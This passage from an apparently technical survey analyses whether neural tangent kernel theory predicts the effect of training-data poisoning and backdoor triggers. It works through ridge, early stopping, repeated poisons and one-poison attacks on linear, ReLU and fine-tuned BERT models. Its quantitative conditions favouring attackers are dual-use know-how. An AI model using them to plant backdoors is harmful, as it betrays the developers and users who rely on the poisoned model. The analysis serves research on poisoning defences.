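R_T=1-\frac{\langle\Theta_T,\Theta_0\rangle}{\|\Theta_T\|\,\|\Theta_0\|}.$$

The dispersion $D_0$ measures how much the kernel at initialisation varies across random draws of the weights. The estimate uses 1,000 draws for each of 16 images. The rotation $R_T$ compares one network's kernel matrix before and after training, using 256 training images. It is zero if training leaves the matrix unchanged or only multiplies it by a constant.

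Dispersion rose with the ratio of depth to the number of channels in the critical and chaotic regimes and stayed small in the ordered regime. At the critical boundary, networks of different widths fell roughly on one curve once they were large enough, as the rough model above suggests. Rotation generally rose with the ratio in all three regimes. In ordered networks with 256 channels, rotation grew about tenfold with depth while dispersion hardly changed.

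A kernel that is nearly the same for every random initialization can thus still change a lot during training. Matveev and colleagues suggest that one reason is the poor training of deep networks in the ordered regime. Such networks may need more steps to reach the target error, and the extra steps may rotate the kernel further. The deepest of them did not learn at all. Across the ordered networks, the rank correlation between dispersion and rotation was only 0.45. Checking the infinite-width theory by sampling untrained networks will miss this change in the kernel.

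Convolutional networks also departed further from the theory than fully connected ones. Matveev and colleagues compared networks of both types whose neurons summed the same number of inputs. At the same initial dispersion, the kernel of a convolutional network rotated considerably more. When the ratio of depth to width was small, fully connected networks at critical and chaotic initialisation had an almost constant kernel. The kernel of the convolutional networks kept roughly the same direction, but its size changed by an amount comparable to its original size.

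That change in size need not alter a poison's effect. A constant factor in the kernel cancels out of both $K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}y$ and a poison's leverage, which is the ratio of two residual similarities. Without a ridge, and with training run to the end, a kernel that changes only in size therefore gives the same predictions as a constant one. The factor would not cancel with a ridge or early stopping.

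A small rotation is less reassuring, because the measure averages over the whole kernel matrix and the large similarities that all images share dominate that average. Leverage depends on what is left after subtracting those similarities. In the earlier example, with a clean point at $(1,0)$, a poison at $(1,0.1)$ and a target at $(1,0.4)$, the poisoned model predicts $+7$ at the target. If training doubles the poison's second feature to 0.2, that prediction falls to $+3$, but the three-by-three kernel matrix rotates by only about 0.00014.

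These experiments cover one family of convolutional networks and one task, with three training runs for each configuration. They also leave out the shortcut connections that let signals skip blocks of layers in modern image networks. Matveev and colleagues note that in residual networks, which have these shortcuts, suitable scaling stops depth and width from interacting in this way. In *Depth-induced NTK*, Tian, Liang and colleagues (2025) prove that a kernel can stay constant during training as depth grows, for a network that sends the output of evenly spaced layers straight to the end. Their proof restricts the weights so that each layer shrinks the differences between its inputs, and it concerns a modified kernel that rescales the gradients. It therefore doesn't show that the ordinary NTK of a deep convolutional network stays constant.

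### Do the kernel and the network make the same predictions?

Lee and colleagues showed in 2019 that a linearised model can closely follow the training of a wide network. Later tests were less favourable. Fort and colleagues studied how the kernel evolves during training in 2020. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (Guillen, Misof and Gerken, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Lee and colleagues and a 2024 study by Wenger and colleagues as finding considerable differences between finite networks and the infinite-width NTK.

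Liu and colleagues tested fully connected networks with 10,000 neurons in each hidden layer. They drew 1,000 inputs with 15 coordinates, rescaled each to length 1, and generated random labels whose covariances equalled the NTK of a network with one hidden layer. They trained on two thirds of the points and tested on the rest. The table gives the root mean squared error on the test points, averaged over 50 trials.

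| Model | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network, width 10,000 | 0.207 | 0.192 |
| NTK in the form that generated the data | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| NTK of Jacot and colleagues | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| NTK without bias terms | 0.081 | 0.084 |
| Kernel of an untrained network | 0.063 | 0.064 |

The networks' errors were about three times those of the matching kernels. Adding a layer reduced the network's error by 7% but barely changed the kernels' errors or slightly increased them. A Laplace kernel, which Liu and colleagues chose arbitrarily, had an error of 0.104 and so came closer to the NTK than the networks did. The researchers conclude that the equivalence does not hold well in practice.

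The kernels have an advantage in this test, because no method can do better on average than regression with the covariance that generated the data. This would not matter if the theorem held, since the network would then share the advantage, but a network can do worse than the kernel for other reasons. One is its random initial output, which contributes to the final prediction unless the experimenter removes it. If the starting weights follow the distribution assumed for the kernel, this contribution is at most about as large as the kernel's own error, and the two together would give an error of up to 0.09, less than half of what Liu and colleagues observed.

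Another possible reason is that the networks had not finished training. They trained for 3,000 or 6,000 passes through the data at a low learning rate, and gradient descent fits the directions with small kernel eigenvalues last. Labels drawn from the kernel have a component in every direction, including these. Comparing each network with its own linearised version, trained for the same number of steps, would have distinguished the effect of slow training from that of a changing kernel.

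Regression with the empirical NTK of the trained network often approximates the network much better than regression with the infinite-width kernel. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) cites several studies that found this, and adds that no complete theory explains when it happens.

Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, tested how closely an NTK model matches a trained network in individual predictions and overall accuracy. They trained a network, computed a version of its NTK that sums over the classes and gives every input a similarity of 1 to itself, and used this kernel to fit a new classifier to the same training data. Then they ranked the test inputs by the probability each model gave to the correct class and compared the rankings with Kendall's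 $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

Over eight combinations of network and data set, $\tau$ ranged from 0.70 to 0.88, so the kernel classifier and the network ordered between 85% and 94% of all pairs of test inputs in the same way. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, $\tau$ was 0.78, although the two models' accuracies differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Accuracy alone is therefore not enough to judge a kernel. Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree about which inputs are doubtful, and this disagreement matters for a poison aimed at one photograph.

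The correlation depended heavily on the choice of kernel. For ResNet-18, it fell to 0.66 without the rescaling that gives every input the same self-similarity, and to 0.63 with a kernel built from the last layer alone. The full calculation for ResNet-18 took 389 hours on one processor. Compressing the gradients by random projection cut the time to just over an hour but lowered the correlation to 0.74.

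### What finite-width corrections repair

One way to improve the theory is to treat the infinite-width kernel as the first term of a series in $1/n$ and calculate the next term. Guillen and colleagues do this for fully connected networks with a method from particle physics that uses diagrams to represent long algebraic expressions. At widths of about 20 and above, the corrected kernel for a four-layer network with a smooth activation closely matched the average over many randomly drawn networks, while the infinite-width kernel was visibly off at such widths.

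They also proved that for ReLU and similar activations, the average similarity of an input to itself needs no correction at any width. Leverage also depends on the similarity between two different inputs, which does need a correction, so finite width can change leverage even in a ReLU network.

However, the correction applies to the average kernel over networks, and a victim trains only one network. A single network's kernel differs from the average by order $1/\sqrt n$, which at large widths is more than the correction of order $1/n$. If both constants were 1, the kernel of a network of width 100 would typically differ from the average by 10%, and the correction would shift the average by only 1%. If the network is known, computing its empirical NTK directly is simpler.

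Guillen and colleagues tested their formulas at initialisation. The same method gives the additional terms that describe how the kernel starts to change during training. But a series in $1/n$ is useful only while its terms keep getting smaller, so it suits networks close to the kernel regime and is of little use for networks whose features change completely.

### Kernels that depend on the training data

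Lauditi and colleagues take the infinite-width limit under the maximal update parameterisation described earlier, in which the internal representation keeps changing during training however wide the network becomes. They show that the trained network can still be a kernel regression, but with a kernel, which they call the adaptive NTK, that has adapted to the training inputs and labels. A second version, for training with added random noise, uses the similarity of the last layer's features.

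The result depends on weight decay, a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ on the size of the weights, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose that multiplying all the weights by a constant $s$ multiplies the output by $s^k$, as holds with $k=2$ for a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases. Then $\theta\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x)=k\,f(x)$. When training on half the summed squared error has come to rest, the pull of the data balances the penalty:

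$$\lambda\theta=\sum_i\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)\nabla_\theta f(x_i).$$

Taking the inner product with $\nabla_\theta f(x)$ and solving for the outputs gives

$$f(x)=\Theta(x,X)\big(\Theta(X,X)+k\lambda I\big)^{-1}y ,$$

where $\Theta$ is the NTK at the final weights. This is kernel regression with a ridge of $k\lambda$. The calculation never uses the width, so it also applies to a finite network that has reached a resting point. Without weight decay it fails, because the final weights still carry a trace of their random starting values.

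Lauditi and colleagues trained a network with 5,000 hidden neurons on 300 images from two classes of CIFAR-10. The adaptive kernel described the network's predictions on test images well when the network was trained with weight decay, but not without it. The adaptive kernels also had a lower test loss than the fixed infinite-width kernels, except in a narrow range of small training set sizes, where learning features led to overfitting.

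The formula describes the trained network exactly, but its use in a theory of poisoning is limited because its kernel can't be written down without the final weights, which depend on all the data, including the poison. In deep linear networks whose training inputs have zero similarity to one another, Lauditi and colleagues found that the kernel gains only a term proportional to $y_iy_j$. Two examples become more similar if they have the same label and less similar if their labels differ. An attacker who changes one label therefore changes that example's similarity to every other example.

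A very small network shows how badly the clean kernel can mispredict the effect of poison. Let

$$f(x)=a_1b_1x_1+a_2b_2x_2 ,$$

with all four weights trainable, small random starting values and weight decay of $\lambda=0.05$. The second coordinate is the trigger. The only clean example is $(1,0)$ with label $-1$. After training, $a_1b_1=-0.95$ and $a_2b_2=0$, and the kernel is $\Theta(x,x')=1.9\,x_1x_1'$. Kernel regression with this kernel reproduces the network exactly, at every input. Now the attacker adds the example $(1,1)$ with label $+1$.

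| | Prediction at $(1,0)$ | Prediction at $(1,1)$, with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training | −0.95 | −0.95 |
| Poison added, clean kernel kept | 0 | 0 |
| Poison added, network retrained | −0.90 | +0.95 |

After clean training, the kernel no longer depends on the trigger, so it does not distinguish the clean point from the poison, even though their labels contradict each other. The kernel therefore predicts a loss of accuracy and no backdoor. However, the retrained network learns the trigger and acquires an almost perfect backdoor. Its new kernel, $1.8\,x_1x_1'+3.7\,x_2x_2'$, again reproduces the network's predictions exactly, but it can be computed only after the attack.

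The network also starts to learn the trigger abruptly. If the poison counts for only a fraction of a normal example, the trigger has no effect until that fraction reaches about 0.026. No estimate based on small changes around the clean model would reveal this threshold. The kernel can also overestimate a poison's effect, as it did with Hayase and Oh's single poison, which was much more effective on the kernel than on the network.

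### Does the kernel predict the effect of changed data?

The most relevant tests come from work on data attribution, in which researchers try to identify the training examples responsible for a model's prediction. The standard check is to remove an example, retrain, and see how the prediction changes. Removing a point is the reverse of adding one, so for a kernel model the one-point formula applies to both.

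Some attribution scores do not estimate this effect. Engel and colleagues define the contribution of a training example $x_i$ as its similarity to the test input multiplied by a fitted weight $w_i$, so the contributions add up to the prediction, apart from a constant. But in kernel regression without ridge, removing the example lowers the prediction by $w_i\,R(x,x_i)$, where $R$ is the residual kernel calculated from the other training points. In the earlier two-point example where the second label dropped out, $x_2$ contributes $-0.8$ to the prediction of 0.8, yet removing it changes nothing. Engel and colleagues never saw a few examples dominate the contributions to a prediction, but a few examples might still be able to change it.

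Many methods estimate the effect of removing training data with influence functions, as Koh and Liang did, which extrapolate from the slope of the loss at the trained model. According to *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025), these estimates are often too small when compared with how far a model's parameters move when data are removed. To see why, suppose that including an example in ridge regression closes 90% of the gap between its label and what the model would otherwise predict there. Removing the example moves the prediction back by that 90%. An influence function multiplies the remaining error, 10% of the gap, by the example's weight in its own prediction, 0.9, and so estimates a change of 9% of the gap.

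For an added example, the same shortcut overestimates the change instead. Calculated at the clean model, it would predict a change of nine times the gap, when the true change is nine tenths of the gap. The error is largest when the model has enough freedom to fit a single label almost exactly, which is also when one poison can have the largest effect. This error occurs even in a purely linear model, so it isn't caused by neural networks or changing features, and the full kernel formula avoids it.

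Even a perfect estimate of an example's effect is hard to verify on a real network, because retraining with different random weights and a different order of examples also changes the predictions. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) therefore compares the distribution of outputs over many training runs with and without an example. With enough runs, the predicted averages correlated with the measured ones, so the effect of a single example is real and predictable. But the successful method followed the derivative of the output through the whole training run and allowed the gradients to change along the way, which takes more computation than using a fixed kernel. Its success is not evidence that a fixed kernel can predict these effects.

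Directly measuring the effect of removing individual training examples takes many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) does this for 50 randomly chosen examples from the training data of GPT2-small, an early language model. For each of 50 random seeds, it compares a model trained on all the data with 50 models that each lack one of the examples, for a total of 2,550 runs. The models within a seed share their starting weights and data order, which reduces the random variation that could obscure the effect. Choosing the examples in advance also matters, because a method might rank the most influential examples correctly and still be wrong about ordinary ones.

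Several attribution methods use gradients in the same way as the NTK. TRAK (Park and colleagues, 2023) compresses these gradients by random projection to keep the calculation feasible for large models, and Engel and colleagues adapted its software for their own kernels. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) uses the empirical NTK to build a Gaussian process, a form of kernel regression that also estimates its uncertainty. The paper tests its attribution scores by removing the highest-ranked groups of examples. In controlled backdoor attacks, the scores also recover the known poison.

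Engel and colleagues ran a similar test. They added a yellow square to a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, relabelled those images, and trained a 21-layer convolutional network. They then used a kernel to find the five training images most similar to each test image, and flagged the test image as triggered if at least three of the five were poisoned. With most versions of the NTK, the method caught nearly every triggered image with almost no false alarms. With the last-layer kernel, it caught about half of them, and fewer than 2% of the images it flagged had the trigger.

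Finding poison is easier than predicting its effect. The kernel came from a network that had already learned the backdoor, so its gradients separated triggered images from the rest, just as the kernel of the small network above reflected the trigger only after retraining. The kernel also matched the network less well than on clean data, with $\tau$ at 0.64 on ordinary test images and 0.57 on triggered ones. The theoretical NTK does not rescale self-similarities, and without that rescaling the values fell to 0.34 and 0.13. Engel and colleagues did not retrain the network without the poison to see whether the kernel could predict the difference.

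For altered examples, DeOliveira and colleagues offer a theory but little evidence from practical networks. They consider training in which random noise perturbs each input at every step. They argue that an input $x$'s average effect on the prediction at a chosen point $z$ stays the same if the noise runs along directions in which $\Theta(z,x)$ is constant, while noise in other directions can strengthen or weaken the effect. Small controlled experiments supported the theory.

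The formula includes the product of the kernel's slope and the error's slope, which is second order in the size of the noise. It leaves out the curvatures of the kernel and the error, which also contribute at second order. The formula may therefore be inaccurate even for an infinitely wide network, and it doesn't estimate how much a finite network would differ from an infinitely wide one.

### Fine-tuned models

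The kernel approximation should hold better when developers fine-tune a pretrained model than when they train one from scratch. Pretraining has already produced useful features, so the weights may have to move only a short distance to fit the new labels. In the criterion of Chizat and colleagues, a small distance between the model's outputs and the labels favours lazy training, as does a large gradient. If the kernel at the pretrained weights stayed constant, an attacker who can poison only the fine-tuning data could not change it, and the second bracket in the formula at the start of this section would be zero.

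The available evidence for this argument is limited. Engel and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base, a language model, to judge whether English sentences are grammatical, and repeated the training four times. The kernel classifier reached a $\tau$ of 0.78, which is a good match but no better than for ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10. In the comparison between kernels, the last-layer kernel reached 0.52 and the NTK 0.81. The gradients of the earlier layers therefore matter even for a pretrained model, and a poisoning analysis that treats BERT as a frozen feature extractor would leave out much of what determines its predictions.

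Engel and colleagues also measured how often each kernel classifier and BERT misclassified the same inputs in the same way. Here the order was reversed, with the last-layer kernel scoring 0.91 and the NTK only 0.67. Neither kernel described BERT better on every measure, which matters when the aim is to predict whether one particular input will change class.

These kernels came from BERT after fine-tuning, so they had already adapted to the new data. Testing whether fine-tuning is lazy would require using the kernel at the pretrained weights to predict the effect of added or altered examples, and then fine-tuning the model on the changed data.

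### When the approximation can be trusted

The kernel gives the exact effect of poison if the attacker can't influence the kernel, as with a frozen feature extractor whose last layer is trained to convergence on squared error. If all the network's layers are trained, the kernel has to stay nearly constant during training on the poisoned data as well as on the clean data. Testing this on clean data alone isn't enough, because the network may develop a feature only because of the poison. In the small network above, the trigger became useful for fitting the training data only after the attacker added poison.

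How constant the kernel has to be depends on the attack. In the example with the poison at $(1,0.1)$, doubling one small feature reduced the leverage from 4 to 2, because the calculation divides by a residual similarity of 0.01. A ridge adds a fixed amount to this denominator, so with a ridge of 0.1 the same change in the kernel raises the leverage only from 0.65 to 0.74. Errors in the kernel therefore affect estimates less when the model has a substantial ridge, or when the poison differs clearly from the clean data, than when the poison is a barely visible perturbation and the model fits every label.

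This also limits what the width theorems can guarantee. If they bound the error in each similarity by $1/\sqrt n$, a network of width 1,000 may be off by 0.03, three times the residual similarity of 0.01 in the example. The errors for two nearly identical inputs will often cancel, so the true leverage may be close to the estimate, but the theorems don't guarantee this. The bound alone would guarantee an accurate estimate of that residual only at widths well above 10,000.

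For a network outside the kernel regime, an estimate from the kernel should be tested by retraining. Retraining is more practical for poisoning than for ordinary data attribution. *LoRIF* needs thousands of runs because removing one randomly chosen example barely changes a language model. A working backdoor changes the predicted class of most triggered inputs, so a few training runs are enough to check whether a backdoor works.

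## Conditions under which a few points can change a kernel model

In the earlier example without ridge, a poison that barely differed from a clean point moved a kernel model's prediction from −1 to +7. A ridge, early stopping, and many clean examples that counteract the poison are all common in practice, and each changes this result.

### The one-point formula with ridge

Write $\Lambda$ for the total ridge, the amount that ridge regression adds to each training point's similarity to itself. Studies that penalise the average loss over $n$ examples usually write it as $n\lambda$, and $\lambda$ has that meaning from here on. The residual kernel becomes

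$$R_\Lambda(x,x')=K(x,x')-K(x,X)\,\big(K(X,X)+\Lambda I\big)^{-1}K(X,x'),$$

and one added poison changes the prediction at the target by

$$f_{\text{new}}(x_a)-f(x_a)=\frac{R_\Lambda(x_a,x_p)}{R_\Lambda(x_p,x_p)+\Lambda}\,\big(y_p-f(x_p)\big).$$

The derivation is the same as before, except that the poison's similarity to itself also rises by $\Lambda$ and the residual kernel no longer removes the clean data's directions completely. If $s$ is the sum of the clean points' squared components along a principal direction of the clean features, the residual kernel keeps a share $\Lambda/(s+\Lambda)$ of that direction. A direction therefore counts as undetermined when $s$ is small compared with the ridge $\Lambda$, even if $s$ is not zero.

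In the earlier example, the clean point has features $(1,0)$ and label $-1$, the target has features $(1,0.4)$, and the poison has features $(1,e)$ and label $+1$. Now let the training set contain 10 copies of the clean point, and let the total ridge be 0.1. The clean model predicts $-0.99$ everywhere along this line. Its residual kernel keeps about 1% of the first coordinate and all of the second. For $e=0.1$ the leverage is

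$$\frac{0.0099+0.04}{0.0099+0.01+0.1}=0.42 ,$$

and multiplying it by the gap of 1.99 raises the target's prediction to $-0.16$.

| Poison's second feature $e$ | Target, no ridge | Target, ridge 0.1 | Clean point, ridge 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | −0.11 | −0.96 |
| 0.4 | +1 | +0.26 | −0.92 |
| 0.2 | +3 | +0.20 | −0.86 |
| 0.1 | +7 | −0.16 | −0.83 |

Ridge removes the advantage of tiny perturbations. The poison at $e=0.1$, which had the largest effect without ridge, no longer changes the target's class, while the poison at $e=0.4$ still does. The poison at $e=0.1$ also changes the prediction at the clean point more, because ridge penalizes the steep slope needed to separate the two points.

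There is now a best size for the perturbation. Let $v_p$ and $v_a$ be the parts of the poison's and the target's features that the clean data leave undetermined, and let $\alpha$ be the angle between them. If the clean data fully determine the rest, the leverage is

$$\frac{\|v_p\|\,\|v_a\|\cos\alpha}{\|v_p\|^2+\Lambda},$$

which is greatest when $\|v_p\|=\sqrt\Lambda$. In the example the optimum is near $e=0.31$, where the target reaches $+0.30$. A poison much fainter than this loses leverage in proportion to its size.

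The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a limit that holds for every kernel and every position of the poison:

$$\text{leverage}\;\le\;\frac12\sqrt{\frac{R_\Lambda(x_a,x_a)}{\Lambda}} .$$

The target's own residual similarity therefore matters as much as the poison's. If the training data contain $k$ clean copies of the target, then $R_\Lambda(x_a,x_a)$ is at most $\Lambda/k$, and no single added point can have a leverage above $1/(2\sqrt k)$. In the example with $e=0.4$, one clean copy of the target with the label $-1$ lowers the poisoned prediction from $+0.26$ to $-0.23$, and three copies lower it to $-0.56$. A backdoor attacker avoids this limit by choosing a trigger that clean examples don't contain.

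The formula thus connects the strength of a single poison to five conditions:

| Condition that favours the poison | Corresponding quantity |
|---|---|
| The clean data leave part of the poison undetermined | $R_\Lambda(x_p,x_p)$ is not small compared with $\Lambda$ |
| The kernel links the poison to the target | $R_\Lambda(x_a,x_p)$ is not small compared with $R_\Lambda(x_p,x_p)+\Lambda$ |
| The ridge is weak or training is long | $\Lambda$ is small, or the training time is much longer than $1/\Lambda$ |
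| The attacker can choose inputs of any length | $K(x_p,x_p)$ has no upper limit |
| Few clean points near the target oppose the change | $R_\Lambda(x_a,x_a)$ is not small compared with $\Lambda$ |

An attacker can sometimes make up for an unfavourable condition with a favourable one. For example, a very long input can outweigh a strong ridge penalty.

### Stability and early stopping

If no input has a similarity to itself above $\kappa^2$, the numerator of the leverage is at most $\kappa^2$ and the denominator is at least $n\lambda$. It follows that

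$$\big|f_{\text{new}}(x_a)-f(x_a)\big|\;\le\;\frac{\kappa^2}{n\lambda}\,\big|y_p-f(x_p)\big| .$$

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, proved a bound of this kind for convex losses in general. If a unit change in the prediction changes the loss by at most $\sigma$, then leaving out one of $n$ training examples changes every prediction by at most $\sigma\kappa^2/(2\lambda n)$. They used this inequality to bound the difference between the error on training data and the error on new data, but it also limits how much an attacker can change predictions. For squared loss with labels between 0 and $B$, they bound the change in the loss by $2\kappa^2B^2/(\lambda n)$. That constant holds only if the model's predictions stay within the range of the labels, and a poison that overshoots can push them outside it.

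With $\kappa=1$, $\lambda=0.01$ and 10,000 examples, the total ridge is 100, and a poison whose label is 2 away from the clean prediction can shift any other prediction by at most 0.02. A shift of 1 would therefore require at least 50 such poisons. With a total ridge of 0.1, the bound for a single poison is 20, which is too large to be informative. The bound shrinks as $1/n$ if $\lambda$ stays fixed as the data set grows, but it stays constant if the developer reduces $\lambda$ in proportion to $1/n$, because the total ridge then doesn't change.

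For an NTK that grows with input length, the bound also needs a limit on the length of inputs.

Early stopping has a similar effect to a ridge. Gradient descent with very small steps on half the summed squared error fits a share $1-e^{-st}$ of a direction after time $t$, where $s$ is again the strength of the data along that direction. Ridge regression fits a share $s/(s+\Lambda)$. With $t=1/\Lambda$, both shares are close to 1 when $s$ is much larger than $\Lambda$, and both are about $s/\Lambda$ when $s$ is much smaller. They differ most in between. At $s=\Lambda$, for example, gradient descent has fitted 63% and ridge regression 50%.

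*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) proves that the risk (the expected squared error) of gradient descent stopped at time $1/\lambda$ is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$, with no assumptions about the features. This bound concerns average error, so it doesn't ensure that the two methods resist a deliberately chosen poison equally well.

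In the example, stopping at $t=10$, which corresponds to a ridge of 0.1, gives a prediction at the target of $-0.14$ for the poison with $e=0.1$ and $+0.57$ for the one with $e=0.4$. Ridge regression gave a similar value for the first, $-0.16$, but a lower one for the second, $+0.26$. If training continues to $t=100$, the predictions rise to $+3.8$ and $+1.0$, and the fainter poison again has the larger effect.

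Granziol found that longer training made an attack more successful in a 110-layer residual network trained on CIFAR images with poison in 2% of the data. He penalised the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which he argues amounts to a stronger ridge in a linear model. With the strongest penalty in this comparison, the attack success rate rose from 6.6% after 90 passes through the data to 70.7% after 450, while clean accuracy rose from 75.2% to 79.1%. With a penalty a tenth as strong, the attack already succeeded in 82.1% of cases after 90 passes, so longer training made less difference. These results are only loosely comparable with the kernel calculation, because the penalty is not a ridge on the network's weights and the features could also change during the extra training.

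### How many repeated poisons are necessary

Suppose that the attacker adds $m$ identical poisons at $\zeta$ with label $y_t$, and that the clean data do not interfere. Kernel ridge regression is a weighted sum of similarities to the training points, and by symmetry every poison receives the same weight $a$. Write $k=K(\zeta,\zeta)$. The regression equation for each poison is

$$k\,ma+n\lambda\,a=y_t ,$$

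in which $k\,ma$ is the model's prediction at the poison and $n\lambda\,a$ is the error that the ridge allows. The total weight of the poisons is therefore

$$ma=y_t\,\frac{m}{n\lambda+k\,m}.$$

Multiplying it by the similarity between $\zeta$ and the triggered input gives Granziol's formula above. While $m$ is much smaller than $n\lambda/k$, each additional poison has about the same effect. At $m=n\lambda/k$, the poisons have half their maximum effect, and each further copy adds less than the one before. Reaching 90% of the maximum takes $9n\lambda/k$ copies.

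The ridge determines whether the attacker needs more copies as the clean dataset grows. With $k=1$ and $\lambda$ fixed at 0.001, the attacker needs 9 copies among 1,000 clean examples and 900 among 100,000, which is the same fraction. If the total ridge $n\lambda$ stays at 1, 9 copies are enough in both cases.

The training schedule can make the same difference. Gradient descent on the average loss with learning rate $\eta$, batches of $b$ examples and $E$ passes through the data has a training time of $\eta En/b$, ignoring the randomness of the batches. This corresponds to a total ridge of about $b/(\eta E)$, which does not depend on $n$. A fixed number of passes keeps the required number of poisons constant, because training uses each poison equally often however many clean examples there are. With a fixed number of training steps, training uses each poison less often as the data grow,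 and the required number rises in proportion to $n$. The required number was also constant in the earlier linear model of poisoned documents because training made a single pass through the data.

All of this rests on Granziol's assumption that clean data do not interfere at the triggered input. Without it, the change is

$$\frac{m\,R_\Lambda(x_a,x_p)}{\Lambda+m\,R_\Lambda(x_p,x_p)}\,\big(y_p-f(x_p)\big).$$

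Granziol's formula is the special case in which the residual kernel equals the kernel and the clean model predicts 0 at the poison. With 10 copies of the poison at $e=0.1$ in the example above, the formula without interference gives a rise in the target's prediction from $-0.99$ to about $+0.03$, but the true prediction is $+2.33$. In this example, the nearby clean points increase the poison's effect.

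Clean data can also make the attack harder. Suppose that the poison and the target share a feature of size $A$ along a direction in which the clean features have squares summing to $s$, and that the clean data determine everything else about them. The poisons then close a share

$$\frac{mA^2}{\Lambda+s+mA^2}$$

of the gap at the target. Clean variation along the trigger has exactly the same effect as a ridge. If each clean example contributes 0.01 to $s$, and $\Lambda$ and $A$ are both 1, closing half the gap takes 11 poisons among 1,000 clean examples and 1,001 among 100,000. A weak ridge alone therefore can't keep the number constant: the clean data must also vary little or not at all in the trigger's direction.

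*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* shows that if the loss is smooth and rises in every direction from the clean optimum, a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of poison moves the weights by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$ and raises the clean loss in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. The effect of one fixed poisoned point therefore vanishes as the data set grows. But the proportionality constant contains the inverse of the curvature, so it can still be very large in directions where the clean data vary little.

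Granziol also proves that, for kernels such as the Gaussian, poisoning can change predictions while having little effect on the curvature that some defences examine.

### Linear models with plentiful clean data

In *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, Granziol and Flynn (2025) analyse ridge regression as the number of examples $n$ and the number of input coordinates $p$ grow without limit at a fixed ratio $c=p/n$. The inputs are Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every direction. Half the examples are labelled $+1$ and half $-1$, and the labels are unrelated to the inputs. The attacker adds a trigger of length $\alpha$ to a share $\theta$ of the data, all originally labelled $-1$, and changes those labels to $+1$. In the limit, the model's output at a new input with the trigger is normally distributed.

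Without ridge and with $c<1$, its mean is

$$\mu=\frac{\alpha^2\theta}{1+\alpha^2\theta}.$$

This matches the formula for repeated poisons with $m=\theta n$, $A=\alpha$, $s=n$ and no ridge. The published mean is twice as large, which seems to be a mistake, because it would approach 2 for a strong trigger even though every poisoned example has the label 1. The extra factor of 2 doesn't affect how the mean depends on the poison fraction. For small $\theta$ the mean grows in proportion to $\theta$, so an attacker with a fixed trigger needs a number of poisons proportional to $n$.

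The variance is roughly $c/(1-c)$ when poison is rare. For $c=0.013$, the ratio for the MNIST digits, the attack reaches 90% success with a poison share of 0.5% and a trigger of about 6 standard deviations. In the linear model of Seddik and Seddik, the trigger had to be about 23 standard deviations at the same poison share because the poison also had to overcome a real difference between the classes, whereas the attacker in Granziol and Flynn's model starts from a success rate of 50%.

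A stronger ridge does not always reduce the success rate in this model, because it lowers the variance of the output as well as the mean, and a classifier uses only the output's sign. With $c=0.013$ and a poison share of about 1%, Granziol and Flynn found that more ridge tended to help the attacker, and they report that experiments on CIFAR-10 agreed. This differs from the two-feature example because their clean data vary equally in all directions. Ridge mainly suppresses directions in which the data vary little, so it protects less against a poison whose trigger lies in a direction where the clean data vary as much as in any other.

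### One poison of unlimited length

A single poison can still control a linear model if the attacker can choose the poison's length. Earlier proofs assumed that the attacker knew every clean training example. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that the attacker knows the number of clean examples $n$, a limit $R$ on their length, a limit $B$ on the model's outputs, and the learning algorithm with its regularisation.

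Their linear classifier $f$ minimises $\tfrac12\|f\|^2$ plus $C$ times the sum of the hinge losses. The hinge loss is zero once an example is on the correct side with a margin of at least 1, and it increases linearly below that margin. The poison has length $r$ and a random direction, and $\tau$ is the largest cosine between that direction and any clean input. If the trained classifier left the poison with a margin below 1, the poison would contribute $Cr^2$ to its own prediction, and each clean example could subtract at most $C\tau Rr$. The prediction would then be at least

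$$C\,(r^2-n\tau Rr),$$

which exceeds 1 when

$$r>\tfrac12\Big(n\tau R+\sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2+4/C}\Big).$$

This contradicts the assumed margin, so a poison of that length must have the attacker's label. A trigger $B$ times the size of the poison then changes the class of any clean input.

The required length of the poison grows almost in proportion to the number of clean examples. For 10,000 inputs the size of a CIFAR image (3,072 coordinates), the largest cosine between any input and a random direction is about 0.08, so the poison must be about 800 times as long as the longest clean input. A check on the range of inputs would find it, and Peinemann and colleagues explicitly leave detection out of their analysis. Their bound is pessimistic because it allows every clean example to oppose the poison as strongly as possible. In experiments on real data sets, they reached 100% success with much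 shorter poisons.

The length requirement changes completely if there is a direction in which the clean data do not vary at all, such as a pixel that is always black. The term $n\tau R$ disappears, and any length above $1/\sqrt C$ is enough, however large the data set. Peinemann and colleagues also prove that the poisoned and clean models then make identical predictions on all clean data, in both classification and regression. For ridge regression in this case, the poisoned model's output at the poison is its label multiplied by

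$$\frac{r^2}{r^2+1/C},$$

which is the formula for repeated poisons with $m=1$, $k=r^2$ and a total ridge of $1/C$. The required length is independent of $n$ only because $C$ is fixed and multiplies the sum of the losses. If the developer penalises the average loss instead, $1/C$ becomes $n\lambda$, and the length must grow as $\sqrt n$.

Peinemann and colleagues extend their result to ReLU networks of any fixed depth without bias terms. They assume random Gaussian starting weights, gradient descent with infinitely small steps on squared loss, and errors that stay bounded throughout training. Each layer must be wide enough for the geometric complexity of the data, and training may move its weights only by a bounded amount. These conditions keep the angles between the poison and the clean data close to those in the untrained network, so the poison's effect can outweigh the combined effect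 of the clean data.

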